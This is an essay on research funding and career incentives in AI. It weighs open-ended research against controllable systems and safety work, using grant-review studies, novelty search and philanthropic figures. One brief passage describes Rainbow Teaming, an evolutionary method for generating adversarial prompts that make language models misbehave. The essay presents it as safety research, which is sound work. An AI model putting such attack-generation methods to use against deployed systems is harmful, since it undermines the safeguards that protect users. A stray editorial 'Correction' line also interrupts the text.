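# Funding and career incentives in AI research: controllable systems versus open-ended ones

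## The claim that AI research rewards obedient systems

Some researchers and philosophers hold that the rewards in AI research go mostly to work on systems that do what people tell them to do, and that work on systems that keep producing new and unforeseen things gets too little. These rewards include grants from government agencies and foundations, company research budgets, investment in start-ups, publication in journals and conferences, jobs, and press attention for a few projects.

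A controllable system, such as a chess program, pursues goals and stays within limits that people set. An open-ended system keeps producing things that an observer finds new and can still learn from. The usual model of open-endedness is biological evolution, which has produced new kinds of organisms for billions of years. AI safety research (work on aligning, interpreting, testing or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control) is part of the dispute because much of it aims to keep powerful systems within limits that people set. Some critics think it takes too much of the money and talent, while many supporters think it gets far too little.

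Grants, citations and venture capital reward work at different stages. Agencies and foundations award grants for proposed work, usually after a panel of other scientists has compared the proposals. A citation is a reference from a later paper to an earlier one, and hiring committees treat a high count as a sign of influence, so researchers receive this credit well after they do the work. Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to grow enough to cover the losses. *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022), an overview chapter for policymakers, compares grants with patents, prizes and procurement contracts and rates grants as probably the best of these for early-stage work. If that is right, a bias in grant panels would harm new ideas at their earliest stage.

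The complaint is fully correct only if open-ended work receives less support than it merits and the reason is what funders and employers want, rather than chance or the difficulty of the problem. It is harder to show that such work receives too little support than that it receives little, since a lack of results can also keep a line of research small. The writers who argue best for the complaint each defend only part of it.

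### Deutsch's argument about method

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computation, writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). An AGI would be a program that could think about anything a person can. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch uses the word "thinking" only for processes that create explanations, which people do by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He excludes Bayesian updating, the revision of probabilities as evidence comes in, because it can only choose among or fine-tune guesses that someone has already made.

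He argues that existing AI improves differently, by having what it can consider narrowed. In chess, the possible continuations from any position form a finite tree that is far too large to search completely. He says every advance in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the program's attention more and more tightly to the branches likely to lead to checkmate. Across the whole field, he claims, all the effort that ever made AIs more capable went into this kind of narrowing. He considers it a good approach to engineering for a fixed goal under fixed constraints.

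An AGI would need the abilities that the narrowing removes. It could learn to win at chess, but it could also decline to play, abandon a winning line for a more interesting one, or invent another game. Its aims would themselves be ideas that it created and revised, so its builders could not specify correct outputs in advance. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview published by the Dutch research organisation TNO, Deutsch said more briefly that anyone who could specify an AGI's behaviour beforehand would already have the answer. He concludes from this that AGI research must abandon the technique of "defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it", however useful it remains elsewhere.

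Deutsch also makes a moral argument. He thinks an AGI would be a person, and *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, by Deutsch and Siskin, summarizes his talk, including the point that shackling an AGI's thinking is slavery. One can accept either this argument or the one about method without the other. In the introduction to the 2019 essay, the editor warns that several other contributors to the same book would think it dangerous to give an AGI the freedom Deutsch wants.

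Deutsch accepts evidence of general intelligence but rejects criteria that builders train towards. He expects people to recognise an AGI when they meet one. The Decoder reported in *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* that he accepted a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Deutsch would be convinced if a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had reached the solution. A grant panel that followed his view would have very little to measure until the project had succeeded.

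Deutsch does not draw that last inference, which is the closest the argument comes to funding. His essay makes no claim about funding, either that agencies or companies prefer obedient systems or that anyone withholds money from the alternative. It also proposes no research programme to fund instead. He even rules one out, arguing that evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world would, if it worked, be the most immoral experiment in history because of the suffering along the way. This makes it awkward to cite him in support of open-ended research, where artificial evolution has been the main tool.

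### Why ambitious objectives can mislead a search

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, computer scientists who work on artificial evolution, arrived at their own case against objectives through experiments. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. "Better" normally means closer to a goal, as measured by an objective function. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) point out that the steps that lead to a goal often look nothing like progress towards it. Their example is the woven finger trap, which tightens when the fingers are pulled apart, so escaping starts with pushing them further in. They call such problems deceptive and add, as a rule of thumb, that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to write an objective function that rewards the right intermediate steps.

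Their alternative, novelty search, drops the goal from the scoring altogether. The algorithm describes each candidate x by its behaviour and measures how far that behaviour lies from its k nearest neighbours μ₁ … μₖ, in the current population and in an archive of earlier novelties:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Candidates with a high ρ reproduce. The program uses the goal only to determine when to stop.

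Lehman and Stanley compared objective-based search with novelty search on simulated robots in mazes. Objective-based search rewarded a robot for ending close to the exit, while novelty search rewarded it for ending where no robot had ended before. In a maze of medium difficulty, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and objective-based search about 56,000. In a harder maze, with dead ends close to the exit, objective-based search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, random selection in 4, and novelty search in 39. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar result from separate trials. In its most deceptive maze, objective-based search failed in all 100 runs and novelty search succeeded in 48.

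Lehman and Stanley report limits to novelty search. When they removed two outer walls from the maze, robots could score as novel by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for the objective-based method. Someone also has to choose which behaviour to measure. Novelty search worked in the closed maze because its designers measured where a robot ended up, which happened to be relevant to getting out. The method is still far from Deutsch's program that picks its own criteria.

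*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023), a reply to this line of work, raises a sharper objection. It describes a method that breaks an objective into parts and selects candidates with lexicase selection, which checks them against the parts one after another in random order. This method also solves deceptive problems, with no explicit mechanism for keeping the population diverse. Perhaps, then, the trouble in the mazes came from using a single crude score, and better objectives would have worked as well as none. Lehman and Stanley anticipated something like this, noting that splitting an objective can make a problem easier or harder, and that for ambitious aims the stepping stones may be impossible to identify beforehand. The reply looks strong for mazes but weaker for goals that nobody knows how to break into parts.

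[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "For mazes the reply looks strong; for goals that nobody knows how to decompose, it has less to offer."]

In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extended their argument from algorithms to life at large. kingcnut's *Review Essay* summarises the book as claiming that steering by objectives will fail people in nearly every meaningful task they set themselves. That claim would cover research funding, but the maze results alone cannot establish it. Scientists talk to each other and change their aims midway, and a funder with hundreds of grantees does not follow a single score into one dead end. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on a funding agency, with repeated trials with and without objectives. The maze experiments give reason to suspect that setting targets does some harm in science,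 but they don't show how much.

### The 2017 statement of neglect

In *Open-endedness*, an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly at the end of 2017, Stanley, Lehman and Soros called open-endedness a grand challenge that almost nobody had heard of. They wrote that interest was "confined to a tiny niche of the scientific world" and that the lack of concerted effort or "substantive funding" had left the field in its infancy. In 2019, Stanley was still arguing in *Why Open-Endedness Matters* that the subject deserved a place beside AI among the great computational challenges.

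Stanley and his two colleagues were well placed to know their own field, but they were also recruiting for it, and they gave no figures for grants, posts or papers. Their explanations for the field's neglect matter more here. They attributed it partly to historical chance and partly to the difficulty of the problem, which had proved harder than it looked. Early researchers had built artificial worlds full of digital creatures, which outsiders could easily mistake for small ecology simulations. Finally, they observed that computer science is organised around problems and solutions, with benchmarks to show improvement, and that open-endedness does not fit this pattern. Only this last explanation resembles the complaint about rewards, but it concerns measurable targets, and they do not accuse anyone of wanting obedient machines.

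They were also friendly to safety research. If open-ended evolution could lead to AI, they suggested, it might be easier to design an artificial world in which cooperation flourishes than to define human values mathematically. The statement is almost nine years old, and investors have since funded new companies that build on open-ended methods, so it is evidence about 2017 and should not be used as a current count.

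### A definition that researchers can test

Any measurement of neglect needs a way to tell which work is open-ended. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a formal one. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, proofs, game strategies or anything else. An observer studies the artifacts up to time t and then predicts a later one, at time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and E for its average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

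- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is on its way.
- Learnability: for every T, and any two earlier times t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

A system that designs aircraft can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. It is open-ended for an aerospace engineering student, who would be surprised by each new design, but less so for having studied the earlier ones. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which would find every design new but learn nothing from any of them, or for an alien with vastly greater knowledge, who would understand everything and find nothing new.

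Under this definition, a system can be both obedient and open-ended. Hughes and colleagues give as their first example AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go. Its successive strategies included moves that professionals would hardly ever have chosen, and people who studied those moves played better. Yet its makers trained it for one testable objective, winning at Go. Deutsch could fairly answer that AlphaGo never had the option of losing interest in Go, and Hughes and colleagues agree that its range is narrow. But a fixed objective evidently leaves room for a good deal of novelty, and a critic who blames objectives for a lack of novelty has to explain this case.

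Hughes and colleagues argue in the same paper that large language models fail the test for a different reason: an observer who can model their fixed training data will eventually stop being surprised by them. They were judging the models of 2024, and they allowed that a model might pass if it learns from its own interactions or recombines ideas within its context.

Hughes and colleagues also take the problem of control seriously. Open-ended systems often lack a well-defined objective that a person could adjust, and they become less predictable by design. How to steer one without ending its open-endedness remains an open problem. Builders of such systems have their own reasons to solve it, since an unguided system might produce only obscure theorems or useless proteins, and a system that people can no longer understand is no longer open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues therefore want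 researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness together, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two camps competing for one budget.

### Three claims to test separately

The general complaint contains three narrower claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Funders prefer stated objectives. Of two equally good proposals, a panel or foundation will tend to choose the one that names its target in advance.
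2. Companies prefer controllable products. They will spend more on making a system follow instructions than on making it produce things nobody asked for.
3. Safety research receives a disproportionate share of money, people or attention.

The claim about stated objectives is older than the current AI boom and not specific to AI. *History Lesson*, a letter in The Scientist prompted by a December 1997 article, complains that American grant reviewers ask for likelihood of success and extensive preliminary data, although nobody can describe a discovery in detail before making it. The letter is one scientist's grievance, but it illustrates the claim. In objective-driven research, a team names a target and answers for its progress towards it. Such research can concern controllable or open-ended systems, since a team might propose to build a more open-ended system and promise that it will reach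 a certain score.

Companies could prefer obedient systems without giving anyone cause to complain. Deutsch himself wants products to be obedient. In the TNO interview, he compared self-driving cars to guide dogs, which do their job better than a person would because they are more dedicated to it. The preference would do harm only if it spread from products to research and displaced work that might otherwise have gone ahead.

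Whether safety research receives a "disproportionate" share of funding depends on the total it is compared with. If, to use invented figures, it received $100 million in a year, that would be 10 percent of $1 billion in philanthropic funding for AI but 0.1 percent of $100 billion in company spending. Similarly, a rising number of safety papers shows growth, but working out their share requires a count of other AI papers too. Even an agreed figure would have to be judged against a standard for what the share ought to be, and critics disagree about where the money should go. Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026), a Chinese profile of a philosopher at Google DeepMind, describes a long quarrel between a safety camp, which expects AGI soon and fears a catastrophe from misaligned goals, and an ethics camp, which thinks that fear distracts from present harms such as algorithmic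 bias. People in the ethics camp who say safety gets too much want money for work on discrimination, while admirers of Deutsch who say the same want it for machines with aims of their own.

One of the three claims can be true without the others. A laboratory might, for example, ask for money to raise a model's score on a public programming benchmark. The proposal has a clear target and a measurable result, so it will appeal to a funder who likes stated objectives. But it is capabilities research, which mainly aims to make systems able to do more. It doesn't increase safety's share of funding, and a higher score doesn't necessarily make the model easier to control. If funders supported only projects like this, the claim about objectives would be true even though safety researchers received no money.

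Some safety research uses open-ended methods. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), by Mikayel Samvelyan and others, which Hughes and colleagues cite, uses one to generate adversarial prompts, inputs designed to make a language model misbehave. An evolutionary algorithm varies the prompts, and language models rate the results for quality and diversity, so the search keeps finding kinds of attack its designers had not listed. An analyst who sorts projects by purpose will count the money spent on this one as safety funding, while one who sorts by method will count it as funding for open-endedness, which the claim says is losing out.

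## How grant panels and scientific credit treat research without a fixed aim

Grant agencies are a good test of whether funders prefer stated objectives, because they score written proposals and choose among them. An applicant states what she wants to find out, how she plans to do it and why she is likely to succeed. Several scientists then score the proposal, commonly for importance and for feasibility, which is the chance that the work will succeed as described. The agency averages the scores, ranks the proposals and funds them from the top until the money runs out. The score at that point is the funding line. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) puts the success rate for the European Research Council's Advanced Grants at around 10 percent and cites a survey of astronomers who spent an average of 116 hours on each application.

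Averaging reviewers' scores works against proposals that divide them. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 7, 7 and 7 out of ten and another 10, 6 and 3. The averages are 7 and 6.3, so an agency with a cutoff of 6.5 rejects the second proposal, even though one reviewer gave it a 10. In *Choose Your Moments*, the economists Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader argue that this hurts novel ideas most, since they seldom get high marks from everyone. The economists asked a large sample of biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical projects with different spreads of scores. The researchers tended to prefer projects that divided the reviewers, especially in areas they knew best, and kept some of that preference when budgets were tight.

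Some agencies have given reviewers more reason to agree with each other. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) piloted a scheme in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals and could earn a bonus for good reviewing. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) points out that such a scheme also gives reviewers a reason to mark down a risky proposal they like if they expect the others to dislike it.

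Luck also plays a large part in decisions near the funding line. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian study that repeatedly resampled reviewers' scores. Of 620 funded grants, 59 percent would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers, and only 9 percent of all 2,705 applications won money in every draw. A rejected exploratory project may therefore have faced prejudice, or it may just have been unlucky in its reviewers.

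### A safe project and a long shot

Take two projects that cost the same. Project A has a 70 percent chance of a result worth 1, in whatever units one likes, and project B has a 5 percent chance of a result worth 20. Their expected values are:

- A: 0.70 × 1 = 0.7
- B: 0.05 × 20 = 1.0

B is the better bet, but a panel that scores feasibility compares A's 70 percent chance of success with B's 5 percent and picks A. Adding a score for importance may not change the result. If A gets 5 out of ten for importance and 8 for feasibility, and B gets 10 and 1, A still wins by 13 to 11. A success at B would be worth twenty times as much as a success at A, but B's full marks for importance are only double A's.

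The researcher has her own reasons to prefer A. If she needs one result before she applies for her next job, A gives her a 70 percent chance of success and B gives her 5 percent. With time for three projects, her chance of at least one success would be 97 percent with projects like A and 14 percent with projects like B. She would need to try fourteen projects like B before success became more likely than not, and few people can try that many before a hiring committee evaluates them. A funder can withstand failures that would end a single career because it backs many projects at once.

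The calculation assumes that the 5 percent chance is known. If the true chance is 3 percent, B is worth 0.6 and the cautious panel was right. Nobody can reliably tell a 3 percent chance from a 5 percent chance by reading a proposal, and the applicant, who knows most about it, has a strong incentive to exaggerate. Some discount for long shots is therefore reasonable, but the calculation doesn't show how much is too much.

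B also differs from research without a fixed aim. A plan to prove a famous conjecture is very risky but has a perfectly definite aim. For an exploratory project, such as building an artificial world to see what evolves in it, nobody can fill in either number, because nobody knows yet what the result would be. Most of the research on grant panels measures risk or novelty, so it should be used carefully as evidence about aims.

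### Why a panel discounts surprises

The caution of grant panels does not have to come from timid reviewers. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, derive it from the timing of the review. Ex ante review judges research before anyone has done it, as grant panels do. Ex post review judges it afterwards, as journals and conferences do. In their model, scientists value an experiment for how much it changes what people believe:

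value of an experiment = the sum, over its possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome) × (value of the change in belief it causes)

The answer depends on whose probabilities the formula uses and whose change in belief it counts. A scientist who wants to publish uses her own probabilities, because she is betting on the experiment's outcome, but counts the change in her peers' beliefs, because they will review the paper. Members of a grant panel have to judge a proposal before there are results, so they also use their own probabilities.

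Gross and Bergstrom illustrate this with an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. Suppose 70 percent of scientists are certain there is none and 30 percent are certain there is, and that a result is worth 1 to a scientist it proves wrong and 0 to one it proves right. A scientist who believes in Martian life expects the experiment to change the minds of 70 percent of her colleagues, so publishing it is worth 0.7 to her. For a scientist who doesn't, it is worth 0.3. Panel members who consider only what they would learn themselves value the experiment at 0, because they are sure they already know the answer. If they consider what their colleagues would learn, their average valuation is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is still below the believer's 0.7.

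The same gap appears with less extreme opinions. Let p be the probability that the scientist gives to some claim and r the probability that all her peers give to it. Gross and Bergstrom score beliefs by their squared error in their numerical example. If the experiment will settle the matter, that score makes the result worth (1 − r)² to the peers when the claim turns out true, and r² when it turns out false. So:

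- value to a scientist who wants to publish: p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
- value to the panel: r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r² = r(1 − r)

Suppose the scientist is certain of a claim to which her peers give a probability of 0.2. The experiment is worth 0.64 to her and 0.16 to the panel. The panel's formula doesn't contain p, so what she privately knows or suspects can't help her unless she convinces the reviewers in the proposal itself. The panel places the highest value, 0.25, on a question when opinion is evenly balanced, with r = 0.5.

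Publication also limits boldness. When experiments are noisy, a community that is nearly certain of an answer will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke, so scientists in the model also avoid questions that their peers regard as closed. Grant panels that ask what the whole field would learn favour proposals that could settle a controversy, while panels whose members ask what they themselves would learn avoid them. Gross and Bergstrom say that, in their experience, funders often don't tell reviewers which question to ask.

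Gross and Bergstrom present the model as a description and don't claim that ex ante review is bad for science on balance. The model applies best to questions that are similar in other ways, since a small advance on an important topic can be worth more than a revolution in one that few people care about. It also starts from a fixed set of competing claims and assumes that everyone agrees on how to read the evidence. Open-ended research may produce a claim that wasn't in that set, and the formula gives no value to that. Reviewers of finished work can at least see what it produced, while panels have to judge proposals beforehand. It is reasonable to expect panels to do even worse with open-ended research, though this extends the argument and Gross and Bergstrom don't prove it.

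For AI, this suggests a difference between cheap and expensive projects. Conferences review completed papers, so a researcher who can run her experiments on the computers she already has can skip the grant panel and benefit from a private hunch. If the project needs a lot of computing time, someone at an agency or company has to approve it in advance, and her hunch doesn't count in that decision.

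### Competition for credit

Scientists also compete for recognition, which can lead them to spread out across different methods as well as crowd into one. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made the classic argument for this in 1990. Suppose a problem has two possible methods, with a 70 percent and a 30 percent chance of working, and ten researchers care only about using a method that works. All ten choose the first. Now suppose they want credit, which everyone who used the successful method shares equally. The tenth person on the first method could expect a tenth of 0.7, or 0.07, but could expect 0.3 by working alone on the second. People keep moving until seven work on the first method and three on the second, when each can expect 0.1. If the methods succeed or fail independently, this self-interest raises the chance that at least one works from 70 to 79 percent.

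Michael Strevens, another philosopher, extended the argument in 2003 to the rule that whoever makes a discovery first gets nearly all the credit. He defended the rule by arguing that a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society. Rewarding only the first discoverer therefore steers people roughly according to how much their work would add.

These models count against the view that careerism always produces conformity, because an ambitious person may choose a neglected line of research for its weaker competition. But Kitcher and Strevens both start with a known problem and ask how scientists divide themselves among the ways of solving it, so neither model covers the discovery of new problems. The models also leave out the risk of unemployment, since the three researchers who take the less promising method keep their jobs when it fails.

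*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates a scientific community in which failure does have consequences. Laboratories pursue risky or conservative work, and the more successful ones spread their way of working. Each setting was run for 1,000 trials of 1,000 rounds. The larger the payoff from a risky success, the more often selection favoured risk-taking. The outcome also depended on the wide variation in risky laboratories' results, not on expected payoff alone. If risky projects are also harder to fund and publish, those laboratories earn less credit and their way of working spreads less. A community could therefore become more cautious because its risky laboratories closed, even if none of its members changed their minds.

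*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), by Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, classified biomedical and chemical papers by whether they repeated known links between chemicals or made new ones. Scientists passed up most opportunities for risky, high-impact work, yet they took more risk than they would have just to maximise citations. The most-cited papers and the papers of prize winners contained more of the rare and risky moves. That fits the idea that scientists take risks to win recognition, but it leaves out those who took the same risks and failed.

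In AI research, these incentives may be taking effect faster. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies an old result from economics to automated research: when an employer rewards what is easy to measure, workers neglect what is hard to measure. Exploratory work is especially exposed because its importance often becomes clear only later, and automation lets researchers adapt to the rewards faster. This warning is plausible, but a lone researcher could also use an AI system to try more strange ideas, and the models of credit would predict some of that too.

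### Two measurements of bias in review

A test of whether reviewers mark novel ideas down should ideally hold the quality of the ideas fixed, which is nearly impossible. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, came closer than most by running a real competition at a US medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. The organisers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it. This gave 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs.

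Boudreau and his colleagues measured the distance between each evaluator and each proposal by comparing the standard medical keywords for the proposal with those for the evaluator's own papers. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. Scores were about 1.1 points higher for the most distant pairings than for the closest, or 0.9 points higher after allowing for how generous each evaluator was. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, the distance itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and his colleagues favour the explanation that experts see more of the flaws.

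The finding people usually cite against grant panels concerns novelty, and it is weaker. The team measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel, other things being equal. Because they couldn't assign novelty at random, they had to adjust for the author's record, the topic, the length and other features. They had these details for only 689 evaluator-proposal pairs, or around fifty proposals at about 14 evaluators each. Without the adjustments, the difference was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

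This result depends so much on adjustments that it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it is right, it applies mainly to the most novel fifth of proposals. Among less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. Boudreau and colleagues also concede they can't rule out that very novel ideas really are worse on average.

The two results have opposite implications for a small field such as open-endedness. Reviewers from other parts of AI would probably assess its proposals, and they might overlook flaws that a specialist would see. They might also misunderstand the most original parts.

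A much larger study suggests that risk hurts a grant's chances more than novelty does. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 grant cycles from 1980 to 2015 at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. They studied renewals of R01s, the standard grants on which most academic medical laboratories depend. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, after adjusting for the investigator, institution and grant.

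| Sign of risk-taking | Fall in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Results at the extremes | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Work that disrupted existing research | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| A turn away from the investigator's earlier work | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Work unlike that of others in the field | 4.0 | 9.5% |

Novel grants, however, were renewed at higher rates. This needn't contradict Boudreau's result, because a renewal panel has already seen what the first grant produced, and an idea that looked strange on paper may look good once it has worked. Azoulay and Greenblatt also had no data on initial applications that were rejected, and the boldest of those may never have been funded. They therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound on the penalty for risk.

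The study is observational, so riskier grants might have deserved fewer renewals for reasons the data don't show. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this possibility seriously but give two reasons to think the penalty is still too high. It appears steeper for novel research, where exploration should be most valuable, and patents later cited papers from renewed risky grants more often than papers from safer ones. In a newer summary of the work, they add that the penalty is sharper for new investigators. These are the people in the worked example who need one result soon, so their own caution and the panel's reinforce each other.

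### Longer grants and the cost of changing direction

If short grants with fixed aims make scientists cautious, longer, more flexible ones should make them bolder. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested this in 2011 by comparing leading biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, with scientists on ordinary NIH grants. The Hughes awards are larger, last longer and have fewer constraints. Scientists who held them produced more papers with very high impact and more with very low impact, and were more likely to change research direction, as one would expect if they took more risks. Wang describes the study as the clearest evidence that a funding rule can raise the rate of exceptional work.

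The awards combine money, time and freedom, so it is hard to tell which of them made the difference. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, separated money from time with a survey experiment. They e-mailed 131,672 professors at about 150 American institutions and used 4,175 of the answers. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of a random amount, from $100,000 to $2 million, and a random length, from two to ten years. The professors then picked, from five options, the two most important changes the grant would allow them to make.

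Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed but, on average, not noticeably more willing to take risks. Professors with tenure, who hold permanent posts, were the exception. Doubling the length of a grant raised their willingness to pursue riskier projects by roughly 7 percentage points more than it did for colleagues without tenure. A seven-year grant does little to encourage risk-taking in a junior professor whose whole career will be reviewed in three years.

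Larger grants encouraged professors to expand their existing projects rather than pursue new directions. But changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 percent, about what a funder might realistically do, moved the share of professors choosing any option by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Professors cared much more about money than about time, and would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year.

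Advocates of open-ended research could reasonably object that this experiment didn't compare grants that have a stated aim with grants that have none, since every professor could spend the imaginary money on any research project. The answers are also hypothetical, and only about 3 percent of the people contacted completed the survey, although Myers and Tham found few important differences between those who did and those who didn't. The survey still puts in doubt the popular idea that adding two years to a grant will lead cautious scientists to do exploratory research.

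In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers estimated what it costs to get scientists to change topic. He looked at how far they would move from their usual work to compete for NIH calls for proposals on specified subjects. Even a small move took a substantial amount of money. The extra money may still have been well spent, because the scientists who applied for these grants tended to be more productive. Some of the reluctance is understandable, since a change of topic can mean new equipment, new collaborators and a year without papers. It may also put existing funding at risk, because the renewal figures show that scientists who turned away from their earlier work were less likely to keep their grants.

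A programme that aims to expand open-ended AI research quickly has to persuade people to leave topics on which they have built a reputation, and it may have to pay well for the move. Switching topics might be easier in machine learning than in medicine, since researchers on very different topics use much the same software and hardware, but it might be harder because of what companies pay people to stay on popular topics. Myers's estimates come from medical research, so they don't show which is true.

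### A test on AI papers

Most of this evidence comes from medicine, where experiments are slow and a laboratory may close if it loses a grant. The Myers and Tham survey is broader, with 703 respondents from engineering, mathematics and related fields. Tenure was the best predictor of how they responded to longer grants. The arithmetic of risk and the Gross and Bergstrom model don't depend on the field. The effects found in medicine could be quite different in size in AI, where a researcher may finish several papers in a year and many of the best-paid jobs involve no grants.

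Wang's study uses AI papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, which publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Wang asked whether it would help to let one reviewer push through a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, a rule known as a "golden ticket". Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given its reviewers such a vote since 2017, and the NSF proposes trials in its 2027 budget request. The argument for the rule is that averaging scores leads panels to reject work that one reviewer loves and the others don't understand.

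The test covers 10,625 papers that the conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang imagined accepting 10 percent more papers each year and chose them from the rejected ones by different rules. One rule selected the papers with the highest average scores. Another selected those with an unusually large gap between the highest and second-highest reviewer scores, after adjusting for the average. Wang then compared how often other papers cited the chosen ones over the following two years, as a percentile among all submissions from the same year.

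Papers chosen by their average score ranked 6.6 percentile points above what a lottery would have picked. Papers with a lone supporter ranked 1.1 points below the lottery, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. The difference in citations was again close to zero. On this evidence, knowing that one reviewer was enthusiastic adds almost nothing to the average score when predicting citations.

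That finding is evidence against the theory that averaging throws away the best ideas in AI, but it doesn't refute it. The reviewers were doing ex post review of finished papers, so they could see the results. About 30 percent of the rejected papers had no citation record that Wang could find. An average percentile is also a poor way to detect long shots. A paper that founds a new field can score at most 100, and a respectable paper might score 70, so the scale hides what made project B worth funding. Wang acknowledges that a lone supporter might still be good at spotting the rare transformative result.

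Human judgement might do better than a formula. At ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research, programme directors choose projects and can overrule the reviewers. According to a study that Wang cites, they favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative, and the resulting projects performed no worse in the short term. Unlike a ranking rule, directors can take into account the arguments behind a low score.

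### The case for stated aims

Funders have decent reasons to ask for an aim. A stated aim gives an official something to check when the grant ends. Public agencies also answer to politicians and taxpayers, and a record of many failures and an occasional major success is hard to defend at a budget hearing, even if it is the best use of the money. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that this pressure may justify some of the penalty they measured.

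Stated aims also let panels compare proposals. An applicant knows far more than the panel about how good her idea is and how hard she intends to work on it, and the panel funds her before it sees results. Carnehl and colleagues cite the fear that grantees will "take the money and run". If applicants stated no aims, a panel would have little to compare except their past records, which would favour established scientists over newcomers. Open-endedness is a small field in which few people have long records, so its applicants might be at a disadvantage.

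A written plan also gives some protection against favouritism. Panel members can have a motive to inflate scores in their own field to bring it more money, which is easier when nobody has to explain what the money is for. Some agencies limit this with formulas. The European Research Council, for example, divides its budget among fields in proportion to the amount applicants request in each, so a panel can't win a larger budget by scoring generously.

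Under this formula, a field's budget can grow because its reviewers' scores are noisy, a point Carnehl and colleagues take from work by Adda and Ottaviani. Noise gives weaker applicants a better chance of winning a grant, so more people apply, and the additional applications increase the budget. A field whose merits are hard to judge in advance could therefore gain money if it had its own panel. Open-ended AI research might be such a field, but it would normally compete inside a larger computer science panel.

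The stated aim also constrains scientists less than critics tend to assume. According to Carnehl and colleagues, a grant differs from an ordinary contract in that it pays in advance without enforceable goals, because the outcome of research is so uncertain. A scientist who wins money for one question can often spend it on a better one that turns up along the way. The aim matters most when the panel decides whom to fund, and it matters again when she applies for renewal and has to explain why she did something else.

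## Government and philanthropic money for AI safety and for exploratory AI

Most of the money given specifically for AI safety research comes from a few philanthropic foundations, and much of it doesn't go through the kind of grant panel described above. Governments have set aside smaller sums for safety. They have also funded some exploratory AI, meaning research on systems that keep learning or that cope with situations they weren't prepared for.

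### The main safety donors

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025.

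The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on his giving, is about a tenth of that size. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, including roughly $29 million for groups working on AI. Most of the rest is for reducing biological risks.

| Funder | 2025 | Plan or forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
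| Coefficient Giving | $351M committed | Over $1B in commitments |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $60M (estimate) | About $350M (extrapolation) |
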